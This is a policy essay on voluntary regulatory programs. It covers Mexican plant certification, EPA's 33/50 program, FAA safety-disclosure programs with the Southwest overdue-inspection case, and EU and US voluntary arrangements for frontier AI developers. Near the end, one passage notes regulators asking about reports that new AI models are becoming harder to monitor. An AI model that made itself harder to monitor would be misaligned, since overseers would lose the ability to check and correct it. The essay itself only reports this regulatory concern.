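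PROFEPA can now spread its 30 inspections over the other 80 plants. The chance of an inspection rises to 37.5 percent and the average cost of ignoring the rules rises to 56, so plants comply if d is below 36. The number of complying plants rises from 50 to about 72, and all of the new ones are plants that did not join. Foster and Gutierrez compare the program to a tax on plants with high compliance costs and a subsidy for plants with low ones, which the regulator can apply without knowing which plants have high costs.

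Certified plants may gain more than relief from inspections. In a companion paper, *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification*, the same economists found that shares of four companies on the Mexican stock exchange returned about 1 percent more than usual on days when one of the companies' plants received a certificate. The sample is small, and the study can't show whether investors expected fewer fines or more sales.

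### Which plants joined

Foster and Gutierrez couldn't observe any plant's costs, so they inferred them from PROFEPA's records for 160 manufacturing industries. The table groups the industries by their inspection rate before the program, meaning the number of PROFEPA inspections per plant over four years.

| Inspection rate, 1992–95 | Inspections that found violations, 1992–95 | Inspections that found violations, 2003–06 | Plants certified |
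| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 2% | 84% | 50% | 4% |
| 2–10% | 79% | 65% | 3% |
| 10–30% | 81% | 65% | 6% |
| More than 30% | 83% | 67% | 10% |

Before the program, violations were about equally common in every group, as the model predicts if PROFEPA inspected more often in industries where compliance cost more. Certificates were most common in those industries. Foster and Gutierrez worked out what the figures would look like if the plants that certified had low, middling or high costs for their industry, and the data fit only if the plants with the lowest costs joined.

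This inference relies heavily on the model. It also requires plants' own costs to follow the same mathematical curve in every industry, which Foster and Gutierrez call "perhaps a bit unnerving".

Blackman, Lahiri and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary Environmental Regulation in Developing Countries*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. Using data on more than 60,000 facilities, they found that the threat of sanctions drove plants to join, so the program attracted relatively dirty ones. Both findings could be right. Makers of cement, paint and explosives certified more often than makers of chocolate or wooden furniture, and a plant that everyone expects to be clean gains little from proving it. Another possible explanation is that PROFEPA forced some plants to make repairs, after which a certificate would have cost them little more.

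The disagreement matters because Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe the certificate as a way for firms to delay inspections and possible fines. If dirty plants used it this way, and the audits didn't make them clean up, PROFEPA was sending its inspectors away from the plants that most needed inspecting.

### Where the inspectors went

If the model is right, inspections should have risen most in the industries with many certificates. In the raw data they didn't. Foster and Gutierrez attribute this to noise, since an industry that happened to get many inspections in the early years will seem to lose them later. To correct for this, they used US inspection rates for the same industries as an instrument. After the correction, inspections shifted toward the industries that PROFEPA had already inspected most, and there was no such shift just before the program. The evidence is only moderately strong,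 since chance alone would produce a shift that large about 3 to 9 percent of the time, depending on the controls.

The increase was also only relative, since the average inspection rate across the 160 industries fell from 31.9 percent in 1992–95 to 18.0 percent in 2003–06. Certified plants were too few to explain the drop. So the program may have helped PROFEPA target a shrinking number of inspections, but it didn't lead to more inspections overall.

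Meanwhile, the share of inspections that found violations fell from about 82 to 62 percent. In the model, this share stays the same among uncertified plants unless something else changes, such as the cost of inspections or the value PROFEPA places on compliance. Foster and Gutierrez say the agency's focus, strategy and resources changed substantially in these years, so the program can't explain all of the improvement in compliance.

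### Pollution seen from a satellite

Mexico had little data on emissions from individual plants, so Foster and Gutierrez used a NASA satellite to measure how much sunlight airborne particles blocked over 2,737 postal areas. They compared each month from March to December 2000 with the same month in 2006, and adjusted for temperature and humidity. They used a business register of about 32,000 plants to identify which industries operated in each area.

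Particles fell more in areas whose industries had gained inspections relative to others, but not in areas with more certified plants. Foster and Gutierrez estimate that a 10 percent increase in certification led to a 3 percent relative increase in inspections, which reduced the satellite measure of particles by 4.5 percent.

The size of this effect is doubtful. In a simple comparison, the link between inspections and cleaner air was weak and only marginally significant. It became about thirty times stronger with instruments based on the distance between plants and their nearest auditors. Plants close to an auditor find it easier to certify, so their industries should have more certificates and, if the model is right, more inspections of the remaining plants. But auditors probably set up near industrial cities, where the air may have changed for other reasons. In one set of estimates, the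 distances also fail a standard test of whether instruments are valid.

The satellite can't tell factory smoke from traffic fumes, dust or wildfires, and it doesn't detect waste that a plant pours into a river. The study measures the change in inspections from 1992–95, but its air data begin in 2000, when PROFEPA had already certified 228 plants. It also doesn't give strong evidence that certified plants failed to improve, because only about 1 percent of plants in the average area had certificates, and even a large improvement at those plants would barely show in the satellite data.

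Other research supports one part of the argument, that inspections make Mexican plants comply. *Monitoring firm compliance and imposition of fines*, a study of air-polluting firms in Mexico City from 2000 to 2008, found that past inspections had a large effect on compliance.

A certificate helps only if the regulator acts on it. *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* examined Mexican plants with ISO 14001, a private standard that some Responsible Care members also use. Recently fined plants were more likely to get certified, and regulators continued to fine certified plants as often as similar uncertified ones. Foster and Gutierrez argue that governments should sponsor certification programs because private certifiers don't benefit from better-targeted inspections.

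### Unofficial relief: EPA's 33/50 program

In 1991, EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 firms to join the program, called 33/50, and 1,294 did. They filed plans, and most set targets, but EPA couldn't enforce them. EPA also called the program "enforcement neutral", so members would get no relief from inspections and firms that declined would get no extra attention.

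Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 1,257 plants belonging to 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995. After allowing for size, industry, pollution and past violations, they found that by 1995 membership had reduced a plant's chance of an inspection in a given year by 26 percent and its chance of enforcement action by 44 percent.

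Firms also seem to have expected this. Those with more inspections in 1989 and 1990 were more likely to join, and a recent enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. But firms in trouble with regulators might also have joined to repair their reputations. Either way, EPA's inspectors were giving relief to firms with worse records in exchange for an unenforceable promise, while in Mexico a plant at least had to pass an audit first.

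Some of the inspections may have moved to firms that stayed out. The share of non-members' plants inspected in a given year rose from 25 percent before the program to 28 percent during it, while the share of members' plants fell from 32 to 30 percent. Enforcement actions became more common for both groups, but more so for non-members. Innes and Sam didn't test whether the freed inspections caused the increase.

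Researchers disagree about whether the program reduced pollution. Innes and Sam estimate that joining led firms to cut releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the reduction below 19 percent. Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappeared once they accounted for changes over time that would have happened anyway. Innes and Sam also accounted for these changes, but studied a broader range of manufacturers.

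Some of the evidence favors the program. Members had cut their releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for non-members, so they weren't simply claiming credit for earlier cuts. But between 70 and 85 percent of the estimated effect came in 1992, the first full year, and companies can rarely redesign a production process that fast, so many were probably carrying out plans they had already made. The true effect is probably well below 45 percent and may be close to zero.

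### Sorting firms by their record

A regulator can also target its inspections without a voluntary program by using what it knows about each firm's past, an approach called *tiered supervision*. Harrington, whom Innes and Sam cite, used it in a 1988 model to explain why firms often obey environmental rules even though fines are small and rare.

In a simple version, the regulator inspects firms in a lenient group 10 percent of the time and firms in a strict group 50 percent of the time. A firm caught breaking the rules pays a fine of 100 and moves to the strict group. It returns to the lenient group when an inspector finds it complying.

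Suppose compliance costs a firm 60 a year. If it never complies, it will stay in the strict group and pay an average of 50 a year in fines. If it complies only while it is in the strict group, it will spend five-sixths of its time in the lenient one, and its average cost will be about 18 a year. So it complies in the strict group to get back to the lenient one, even though complying costs more than the fines it avoids while in the strict group.

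The regulator makes about 17 inspections a year for every 100 such firms. If it spread those visits evenly, breaking the rules would cost 17 on average and no firm would comply. With two groups, about a sixth of the firms comply at any time.

But a place in the lenient group doesn't show that a firm is careful. In this example, every firm there is breaking the rules, while the firms in the strict group obey them. Careful firms would be in the lenient group too, but the regulator couldn't tell them from firms that had relaxed after their last inspection. The regulator can learn more from a certificate, if the audit behind it is honest. British regulators combine the two methods under "earned recognition", which lets firms qualify for fewer visits through a good record or an approved outside audit.

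Mexico already sorts plants by their past violations to some extent. *Environmental deterrence in developing countries*, a study of Mexico's program for monitoring toxic releases, found that one more priority violation raised a plant's chance of inspection by seven percentage points. In 2026 the environment ministry proposed a public register of offenders to discourage repeat violations, Periódico Zócalo reported.

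### When nobody redirects the inspections

The benefit of sorting firms disappears if the regulator drops the freed inspections instead of moving them to the firms that stay out. The table uses the earlier example of 100 plants.

| Program | Inspections a year | Chance of inspection for uncertified plants | Plants complying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 30 | 30% | 50 |
| Yes | 30 | 37.5% | 72 |
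| Yes | 24 | 30% | 50 |
| Yes | 15 | 18% | 17 |
| No | 15 | 15% | 5 |

If the government cuts the six inspections that the certified plants would have received, it saves money, but compliance is the same as before the program and the air gets no cleaner. If it halves the number of inspections, only the certified plants comply, and slightly fewer plants get certified because a weaker threat gives them less reason to join. The program still helps, since only five plants would comply without it at that level of inspection. But a government that used the program to justify halving inspections would have gone from 50 complying plants to 17.

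An agency could easily miss this, because every certified plant would still pass its audit, and with fewer inspections the agency would find fewer violations. OSHA's exemption for VPP sites carries the same risk.

The average inspection rate in Mexico fell by more than 40 percent between the two periods that Foster and Gutierrez studied, so the threat of inspection was weakening while the program ran. Inspections are still sparse. Vanguardia's *Coahuila se ubica en top 3 en inspecciones ambientales federales* reports that PROFEPA made 120 industrial inspections in the northern state of Coahuila in the first nine months of 2025, the third-highest number of any state. Of the 97 with published results, 63 found irregularities, nearly all minor.

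Targeted inspections can find many more violations. In August 2026, PROFEPA inspected at least ten plants suspected of secretly discharging waste into the Lerma river and suspended operations at almost all of them because of violations, according to Diario Amanecer's *PROFEPA suspende empresas por descargas clandestinas al río Lerma* (2026).

PROFEPA still issues Clean Industry certificates, which last two years. Cuarto Poder's *Certifican empresas por desempeño ambiental* reports that an airport in the program since 1997 has just renewed its certificate for the eleventh time, after submitting a report that PROFEPA rated. Rules published in July 2026 cut the paperwork for renewals and gave PROFEPA at most 25 working days to process them, according to Hernández Gallego's *Acciones de simplificación para trámites y servicios*. Faster renewals make the certificate easier for careful plants to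 keep, but they leave PROFEPA less time to notice that a plant has become careless.

In a newer Mexican program, public technical institutes will advise firms for 12 months on finding and correcting violations, and 392 firms have expressed interest, according to Expansión Política's *Profepa suma 24 institutos tecnológicos para asesorar a empresas en materia ambiental* (2026). PROFEPA's head said the agency would still inspect and penalize participants. The institutes may also supply technical evidence for enforcement cases, so firms hiding violations have a reason to stay away. Careful firms may hesitate too, unless PROFEPA makes clear how it will treat the problems they reveal.

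## Protection for reporting hazards: aviation's disclosure programs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, promises not to punish people and companies for most of the mistakes and violations they report. Four programs rely on this promise, and each collects information from a different source.

### Four ways to report

The oldest program is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA began it in 1975, after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash showed how little safety information people in aviation shared, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The FAA soon put NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, in charge of the reports. Anyone can file a report.

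Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA stamps the strip of the form that identifies her, returns it without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else in the report that could identify her or others. If FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she has the stamped strip. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. FAA promises never to ask NASA for the reports, and it states that NASA has never breached their confidentiality.

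The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) collects safety reports from employees of airlines, repair stations and similar companies. The company, FAA and usually a union sign an agreement for each group of workers, such as pilots or mechanics. There were 172 agreements by 2009. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the current rules. A committee with one member from each party reviews every report and must agree on whether to accept it and what to do next, such as retraining. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, FAA's member decides whether to accept the report. FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, and the company can't use the report to discipline anyone. The company may reject the committee's advice about company systems, but the program's manager has to record why.

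In flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), an airline analyzes data from aircraft recorders on routine flights to spot trends, such as steep approaches to a particular airport, before they cause an accident. Under FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the airline keeps the data on individual flights and sends FAA only summary statistics. FAA can't use either in an enforcement case unless the case involves a criminal or deliberate act. Airlines and pilots' associations had said they would stop taking part unless FAA wrote this protection into a regulation.

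Finally, an airline can report its own violations through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which dates back at least to the FAA's *Air Carrier Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Procedures* (1992).

| Program | Who reports | Who receives the report | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone | NASA | Anonymity, and no fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation |
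| Aviation Safety Action Program | Employees of a participating company | Committee of company, union and FAA | No FAA action, and no company discipline based on the report |
| Flight operational quality assurance | Airline, from flight recorders | Airline keeps flight data, FAA gets summaries | No use of the data in enforcement |
| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Airline or other certified company | FAA inspector assigned to the company | No FAA action if FAA accepts the report |

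Airlines and pilots also worried that the press and public would get hold of the data. A federal statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile, now limits disclosure of ASAP reports and FOQA data. FAA also keeps airlines' own disclosures confidential if the airline labels them correctly. Confidentiality encourages reporting, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether FAA is too lenient with an airline.

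### An airline's disclosure, from discovery to closure

Suppose an airline finds that an error in its maintenance software has let three aircraft fly past the date for an inspection of their cargo doors. FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) describes six stages for such a case:

1. The airline stops flying the three aircraft and notifies its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees its maintenance, within 24 hours of the discovery. A senior manager submits the notice or signs a letter that goes with it.
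2. The inspector checks that the violation was neither intentional nor reckless, that it has stopped, and that it doesn't cast doubt on the airline's fitness to operate. If the inspector accepts the disclosure, a more senior FAA manager has to agree.
3. The airline sends a written report within 10 business days, or 30 calendar days if it needs longer to work out a solution. It identifies the root causes and proposes a "comprehensive fix", with dates and the name of the person responsible.
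4. The inspector assesses the risk and sends the report back until the fix is acceptable.
5. The airline carries out the fix while FAA monitors it, and then audits the results itself.
6. The inspector and the senior manager both sign off, and FAA closes the case by email without a penalty.

If the airline doesn't meet the conditions, FAA can reject the report and use everything in it as evidence. FAA won't normally accept a disclosure of a violation it already knows about, but it makes an exception if it learned of the violation from an employee's ASAP report. Without this exception, airlines would have a reason to discourage employees from reporting.

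These terms are stricter on timing than EPA's Audit Policy, which allows 21 days, but more generous on money. FAA doesn't collect even what the airline saved by breaking the rule, so the airline's main cost is fixing the problem. That can be expensive, because an aircraft waiting for an inspection earns no money.

### What FAA doesn't protect

Each program has its own exclusions, but they overlap a good deal:

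- **Deliberate violations.** All four programs exclude them, although the ASAP committee may accept a report from a pilot who broke a rule to deal with an emergency in flight.
- **Crimes.** NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and FAA with the names still on them. ASAP also excludes reports that involve alcohol, drugs or falsified records.
- **Reckless conduct.** ASAP and the airline disclosure program exclude it.
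- **Accidents.** NASA forwards reports about accidents to FAA and the accident investigators, again with names. FAA ordinarily rejects an airline's disclosure if it is connected with an accident.
- **Unfitness.** A violation that shows a pilot or airline isn't competent to hold a certificate gets no protection from the NASA program or the airline disclosure program. ASAP can deal with an employee's lack of competence through retraining.

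Protection for a report also doesn't stop FAA from investigating the same event with evidence from elsewhere. If ASAP excludes a report for a reason other than crime, drink, drugs or falsification, such as recklessness, FAA may use basic facts like the date and flight number to begin its own investigation, but not the report itself. So an employee whose report ASAP excludes for recklessness has more protection than an airline whose disclosure FAA rejects.

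These exclusions work only if someone recognizes that a case falls outside the program. In 2008 Congress heard about a mechanic who was sucked into an engine and killed while pilots were running it for maintenance. The pilots reported the accident through ASAP, and the program's committee accepted the report. FAA's guidance at the time didn't specifically rule out fatal accidents, and the 2020 list of exclusions still doesn't mention accidents.

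### Southwest's overdue inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA then began requiring repeated inspections of older 737s for cracks. Under the rule in force in 2006, airlines had to inspect parts of an aircraft's fuselage every 4,500 flights once it had made 35,000 flights.

On March 14, 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed these inspections. The FAA later counted 59,791 flights by 46 overdue aircraft since June 18, 2006, an average of about 1,300 each. The Transportation Department's auditors estimated that the overdue aircraft carried 6 million passengers. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) gives the main findings. *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008), by Calvin Scovel,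 then the department's inspector general, gives a more detailed timeline.

Southwest told its principal maintenance inspector on March 15 that 100 aircraft might be affected. FAA's rules required the airline to ground them and the inspector to make sure it did. Instead, he encouraged Southwest to use the disclosure program, which would spare it a penalty. In its formal disclosure on March 19, Southwest put the number of aircraft at 47 and indicated that it had stopped flying them, but it was still flying them with the inspector's knowledge.

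On March 22 another FAA inspector, at Chicago's Midway Airport, saw a mechanic repairing a crack in an aircraft that the inspector believed was covered by the disclosure. It had flown the day before. A colleague told the inspector that the principal inspector had given Southwest permission to keep flying. Southwest finished the inspections on March 23, after the disclosed aircraft had made another 1,451 flights with about 145,000 passengers. It found cracks in five of them according to the auditors, or six according to AIN's *FAA Proposes Hefty Fine for Southwest Airlines* (2008).

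To address the problem, Southwest counseled its staff on reviewing FAA's directives properly and added one employee. The principal inspector accepted this in April and closed the case. Southwest then reported missed inspections five more times, including for three more aircraft under the same directive. It found another aircraft only because the auditors asked it to check its figures.

Two FAA inspectors objected. One had raised concerns in 2003 about how Southwest complied with safety directives, but his supervisor, the principal inspector, had blocked a wider review. After he complained about the 2007 disclosure, someone made an anonymous complaint against him. The FAA took him off his oversight duties for five months, though nobody substantiated the complaint. The principal inspector, who merely moved to another office, later admitted he should have grounded the aircraft but had felt this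 would have "negative consequences for the FAA".

An FAA review in April 2007 had already concluded that he condoned the flights. The FAA began enforcement against Southwest only in November and proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008, a month after a House committee asked the inspector general to investigate. Southwest responded that it had found a gap in its documentation, reported it voluntarily and agreed on a solution with the FAA. Its chief executive said the airline had completed over 99 percent of the inspections and had reinspected the aircraft within ten days.

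The FAA and Southwest settled for $7.5 million, a penalty that would double if Southwest failed to make specific safety improvements, according to AviationPros' *FAA Settles Southwest Airlines Civil Penalty for $7.5 Million*. NBC DFW's *Southwest Fined for Flying Without Inspections* reports that there were 13 required improvements. The fine came to about $1.25 for each passenger who had flown on the aircraft overdue for inspection.

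### What the case reveals about abuse

Disclosing the violation cost Southwest almost nothing, while grounding the aircraft could have been expensive. At an assumed $100 a ticket, the 145,000 passengers who flew after the discovery would have brought in $14.5 million, more than FAA's proposed fine. This overstates what Southwest would have lost, because it could have rebooked many of them and inspected the aircraft in turn. Scovel found that several of the aircraft had landed more than once at airports where they could have been inspected. Even so, stopping the violation immediately was the program's most expensive requirement, and the inspector waived it.

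FAA's office had become too close to Southwest. A former FAA inspector who had reported to the principal inspector became Southwest's compliance manager within two weeks of leaving the agency. He managed both the airline's compliance with safety directives and its disclosures to FAA. Since 2003, FAA had also followed a "customer service" policy that defined its customers as the companies and people it certified, and the auditors thought this policy had harmed FAA's oversight.

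A disclosure program is less likely to catch an airline's repeated failures if nobody checks the airline in other ways. FAA was supposed to examine Southwest's system for complying with safety directives every five years but hadn't done so since 1999. When Southwest made its disclosure, FAA hadn't completed 21 key inspections there for at least five years. In 2005 auditors had found that FAA inspectors at five large airlines had missed 26 percent of their planned inspections, more than half of them in areas where the inspectors had already identified risks.

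The DOT Office of Inspector General made eight recommendations. The FAA agreed to implement six, including having a second official review each disclosure and requiring a cooling-off period before former inspectors could represent airlines they had overseen. It refused to rotate supervising inspectors between airlines and only partly accepted an independent body to investigate FAA employees' safety concerns.

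The disclosure process now includes the second review. A 2012 law also requires the FAA to check whether an earlier violation had the same root causes. But a later FAA investigation found that the office overseeing Southwest had again accepted events that didn't meet a disclosure program's criteria, including two accidents in 2019. The office had also allowed Southwest to fly 88 aircraft knowing that required inspections were incomplete. A second review may not help much if the whole office has become too lenient.

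### Buying information from every airline

VPP and the customs program are meant to attract careful firms and keep careless ones out, but FAA's programs are open to nearly everyone. An airline can disclose violations without having an internal audit program, and since 2018 the law has presumed that an employee's ASAP report qualifies, according to FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*. FAA wants careless airlines to report too, because they probably have more hazards to report. It gives up penalties to get that information, not to sort careful airlines from careless ones.

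FAA sometimes mixes the two aims. It waives pilots' penalties partly because it regards a report to NASA as evidence of a "constructive attitude". But AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, and a pilot who expects FAA to find out about a mistake has good reason to file whatever her attitude. Careful and careless pilots will therefore both file, as in Spence's pooling outcome, so the regulator learns little about which type a pilot is from the fact that she filed.

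The number of disclosures doesn't identify the careful airlines either. A careful airline might commit 10 violations a year and find 8 of them, while a careless one commits 40 but searches less thoroughly and also finds 8. If both disclose everything they find, the FAA learns of 16 violations that it might otherwise have missed, but both airlines have disclosed the same number.

Repeat violations after disclosure can tell the two airlines apart. Suppose the careful airline's fixes work nine times in ten, while the careless airline mostly counsels its staff, which works three times in ten. The careful airline will have about one repeat of those violations and the careless one between five and six. Southwest's eight violations of four directives in about 16 months therefore gave FAA more evidence about the airline than any single disclosure did. The evidence isn't perfect, since two violations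 of the same rule can have different causes. FAA can use it only if someone compares new disclosures with old ones, which the principal inspector didn't do.

Joining FOQA is also weak evidence of care, because a careless airline might join to save money. An early FAA estimate put the annual cost for an airline with 50 aircraft at about $760,000 and the savings on fuel, engine maintenance and accidents at $1.65 million.

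Waiving fines in exchange for information weakens deterrence. An airline that skimps on its maintenance records can keep the savings, disclose the missed inspections and pay no fine. If FAA accepts poor fixes, the airline can do this repeatedly. Scovel warned that the programs could become "an easy amnesty path for perpetual safety violators", but he supported the idea of self-disclosure and didn't want FAA to go back to relying mainly on fines.

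### Whether flying became safer

The reports seem to contain information about real hazards. According to *FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2014), an audit by the inspector general, most airline disclosures concern maintenance. The leading causes are documentation errors, overdue inspections and maintenance mistakes, and the violations range from minor to major.

Airlines' disclosures look more useful than firms' reports of unregistered batteries to EPA. One reason may be that an airline pays no fine for reporting even a costly violation. Another may be that aviation inspectors know the airline well enough to find serious violations on their own, which makes keeping quiet riskier.

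Showing that the programs prevented accidents is much harder. FAA's circulars present the reports as a way to find the precursors of accidents, but they don't estimate how many accidents this has prevented. The 2001 FOQA rule cites a trial that began in 1995, which concluded that the data could significantly improve safety, training and maintenance, but that finding is not a comparison of accident rates.

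Such a comparison would be difficult. Fatal accidents are so rare that a decade without one at an airline, as at a solvent plant, would be weak evidence of whether the program had worked. Researchers also lack a comparison group like the one Toffel and Short had for EPA's policy, because there are few airlines and nearly all can use the same programs.

The number of reports doesn't show whether flying is becoming safer. If 1,000 hazardous events occur in a year and people report 20 percent of them, FAA and NASA receive 200 reports. If only 800 events occur the next year but people trust the programs more and report 40 percent, the agencies receive 320. Reports have risen by 60 percent even though there were fewer hazardous events. FOQA data are better for measuring trends because flight recorders collect them automatically, whether or not anyone files a report. An airline can use them to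 check whether steep approaches have become rarer since it changed its training.

### What the programs depend on

Airlines make many similar flights, and small deviations are much more common than crashes, so people have plenty to report and an airline can see fairly quickly whether a fix has worked. Reporting programs would be less effective for a hazard that produced few near misses before a disaster, which is a problem for proposals to copy them for AI developers.

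The FAA also assigns inspectors to each airline. They need enough technical knowledge to tell a lasting fix from a promise to counsel staff, and enough access to find out whether the airline has stopped flying an aircraft. Working closely with an airline can also make them lenient, as it did at Southwest, so they need supervision from people who don't deal with the airline every day. Reports that go to NASA avoid part of this problem, because the inspector assigned to the airline doesn't control them.

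Finally, inspectors can ground an aircraft, and FAA can still fine an airline that hides a violation. In April 2026, FAA proposed fining Southwest $304,272, or about $27,700 per employee, for allegedly failing to do all the required follow-up drug and alcohol tests on 11 employees who had tested positive (FAA 2026). FAA has a separate disclosure program for violations of its testing rules, so the threat of such fines gives an airline a reason to report a missed test before an inspector finds it.

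## Voluntary programs for AI developers in the European Union and the United States

Governments don't have inspectors inside the companies that train the most capable AI models, as the FAA does at airlines, so they have offered these companies voluntary programs. In the European Union, a law with fines applies to every developer, whether or not it joins a program. In the United States, companies have mostly made promises to the White House, and any threat backing those promises comes from outside the programs.

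### The EU code

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide *general-purpose AI models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These models can do many different tasks. Every provider must document its models and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also manage severe, wide-reaching risks, which the law calls systemic. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

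The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign and follow the code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

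In its answers to common questions, the European Commission adds that signatories "benefit from increased trust" and that it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the code. Companies that don't sign have to report what they do instead and how it satisfies the law, for instance through a gap analysis comparing their measures with the code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will know less about them.

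Nobody checks a company before it joins. A senior executive signs a form and emails it to the AI Office, and the company can withdraw at any time. When the code was new, the AI Office also said it would assume good faith if signatories didn't carry out all their commitments immediately. That was reasonable, but fines were still a year away, so a careless company could have signed in 2025 with almost no burden or risk.

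The cost of signing the code now depends on how well the AI Office checks compliance. If signing makes close scrutiny less likely, the code has the same flaw as inspection relief, because careless developers gain more from it than careful ones. A careless developer with a turnover of €10 billion could avoid a fine of up to €300 million, while a careful one would save only the cost of answering questions.

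The Commission could avoid this by examining signatories as often as non-signatories, but against a clearer standard. Signing would then bring legal certainty and less paperwork, which a careful company should value at least as much as a careless one. It isn't clear from the promise of "increased trust" whether the Commission intends to do this.

Some of the code's commitments are easy to meet on paper. Under Commitment 8, a provider has to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and auditing risks, give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities. The checklist will help careful companies comply, but careless ones can also use it to produce the right organization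 chart, which doesn't show whether the person in charge of risk could delay a product launch.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29.

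According to Mondaq, one group of the Commission's requests for information covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but the commissioner responsible reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Providers can be fined for misleading answers, and if an answer is inadequate, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation of the model.

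The AI Office was right to pursue companies that had ignored both the rule and the office's informal approaches, because a voluntary code needs enforcement behind it. But a missing summary is easy to spot from outside and, like the unregistered batteries in EPA's files, shows little about how a company handles its most serious hazards.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the whole code, for more details about recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

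So signing the code hasn't protected companies from scrutiny, which is encouraging. But the Commission asked these questions only after the incidents had made headlines around the world, much as OSHA learned of violations at VPP sites after someone had been hurt. Uuk also reports on an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and they urge the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary, which suggests that by late November it had not gone much beyond asking questions.

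Companies also publish their own accounts. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety work fits the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Such an account gives outsiders claims to check, but on its own it is no better evidence than the ratings that Responsible Care members gave themselves.

### Testing before release in the United States

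The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main US program for testing unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government test their models during the Biden administration, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). By then the center had reportedly completed dozens of evaluations. It checks for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

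FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with the center on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models to pass. This makes the test harder to fake than VPP's site visits, which companies know about in advance.

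But the test measures a model rather than its developer. Two companies can train equally capable models even if only one guards its model against theft and watches for misuse. A careless developer that does little testing of its own might gain the most from free tests by government experts. The government can learn about a hazard through the agreements, but it learns little about how careful a company is from the company's decision to join.

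President Trump added a second route with an executive order on June 2, 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order ruled out mandatory licensing and called for a framework that would let developers give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the order as a continuation of the Biden administration's voluntary commitments, with more emphasis on national security.

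Companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in August, but the administration still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes it from news reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers only *closed* models, whose developers don't release the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. A covered model must also be state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, though the person said nobody had clearly defined either condition. During the review, the developer's own staff may have limited access to the model.

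Submitting a model can therefore be expensive. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a 30-day delay costs $300 million, whether the developer is careful or careless. A promise to clear well-guarded models in a week would be a strong reward, like fast clearance at customs. Nolan reports no such promise, and a company that hasn't seen the terms can't easily compare their costs and benefits.

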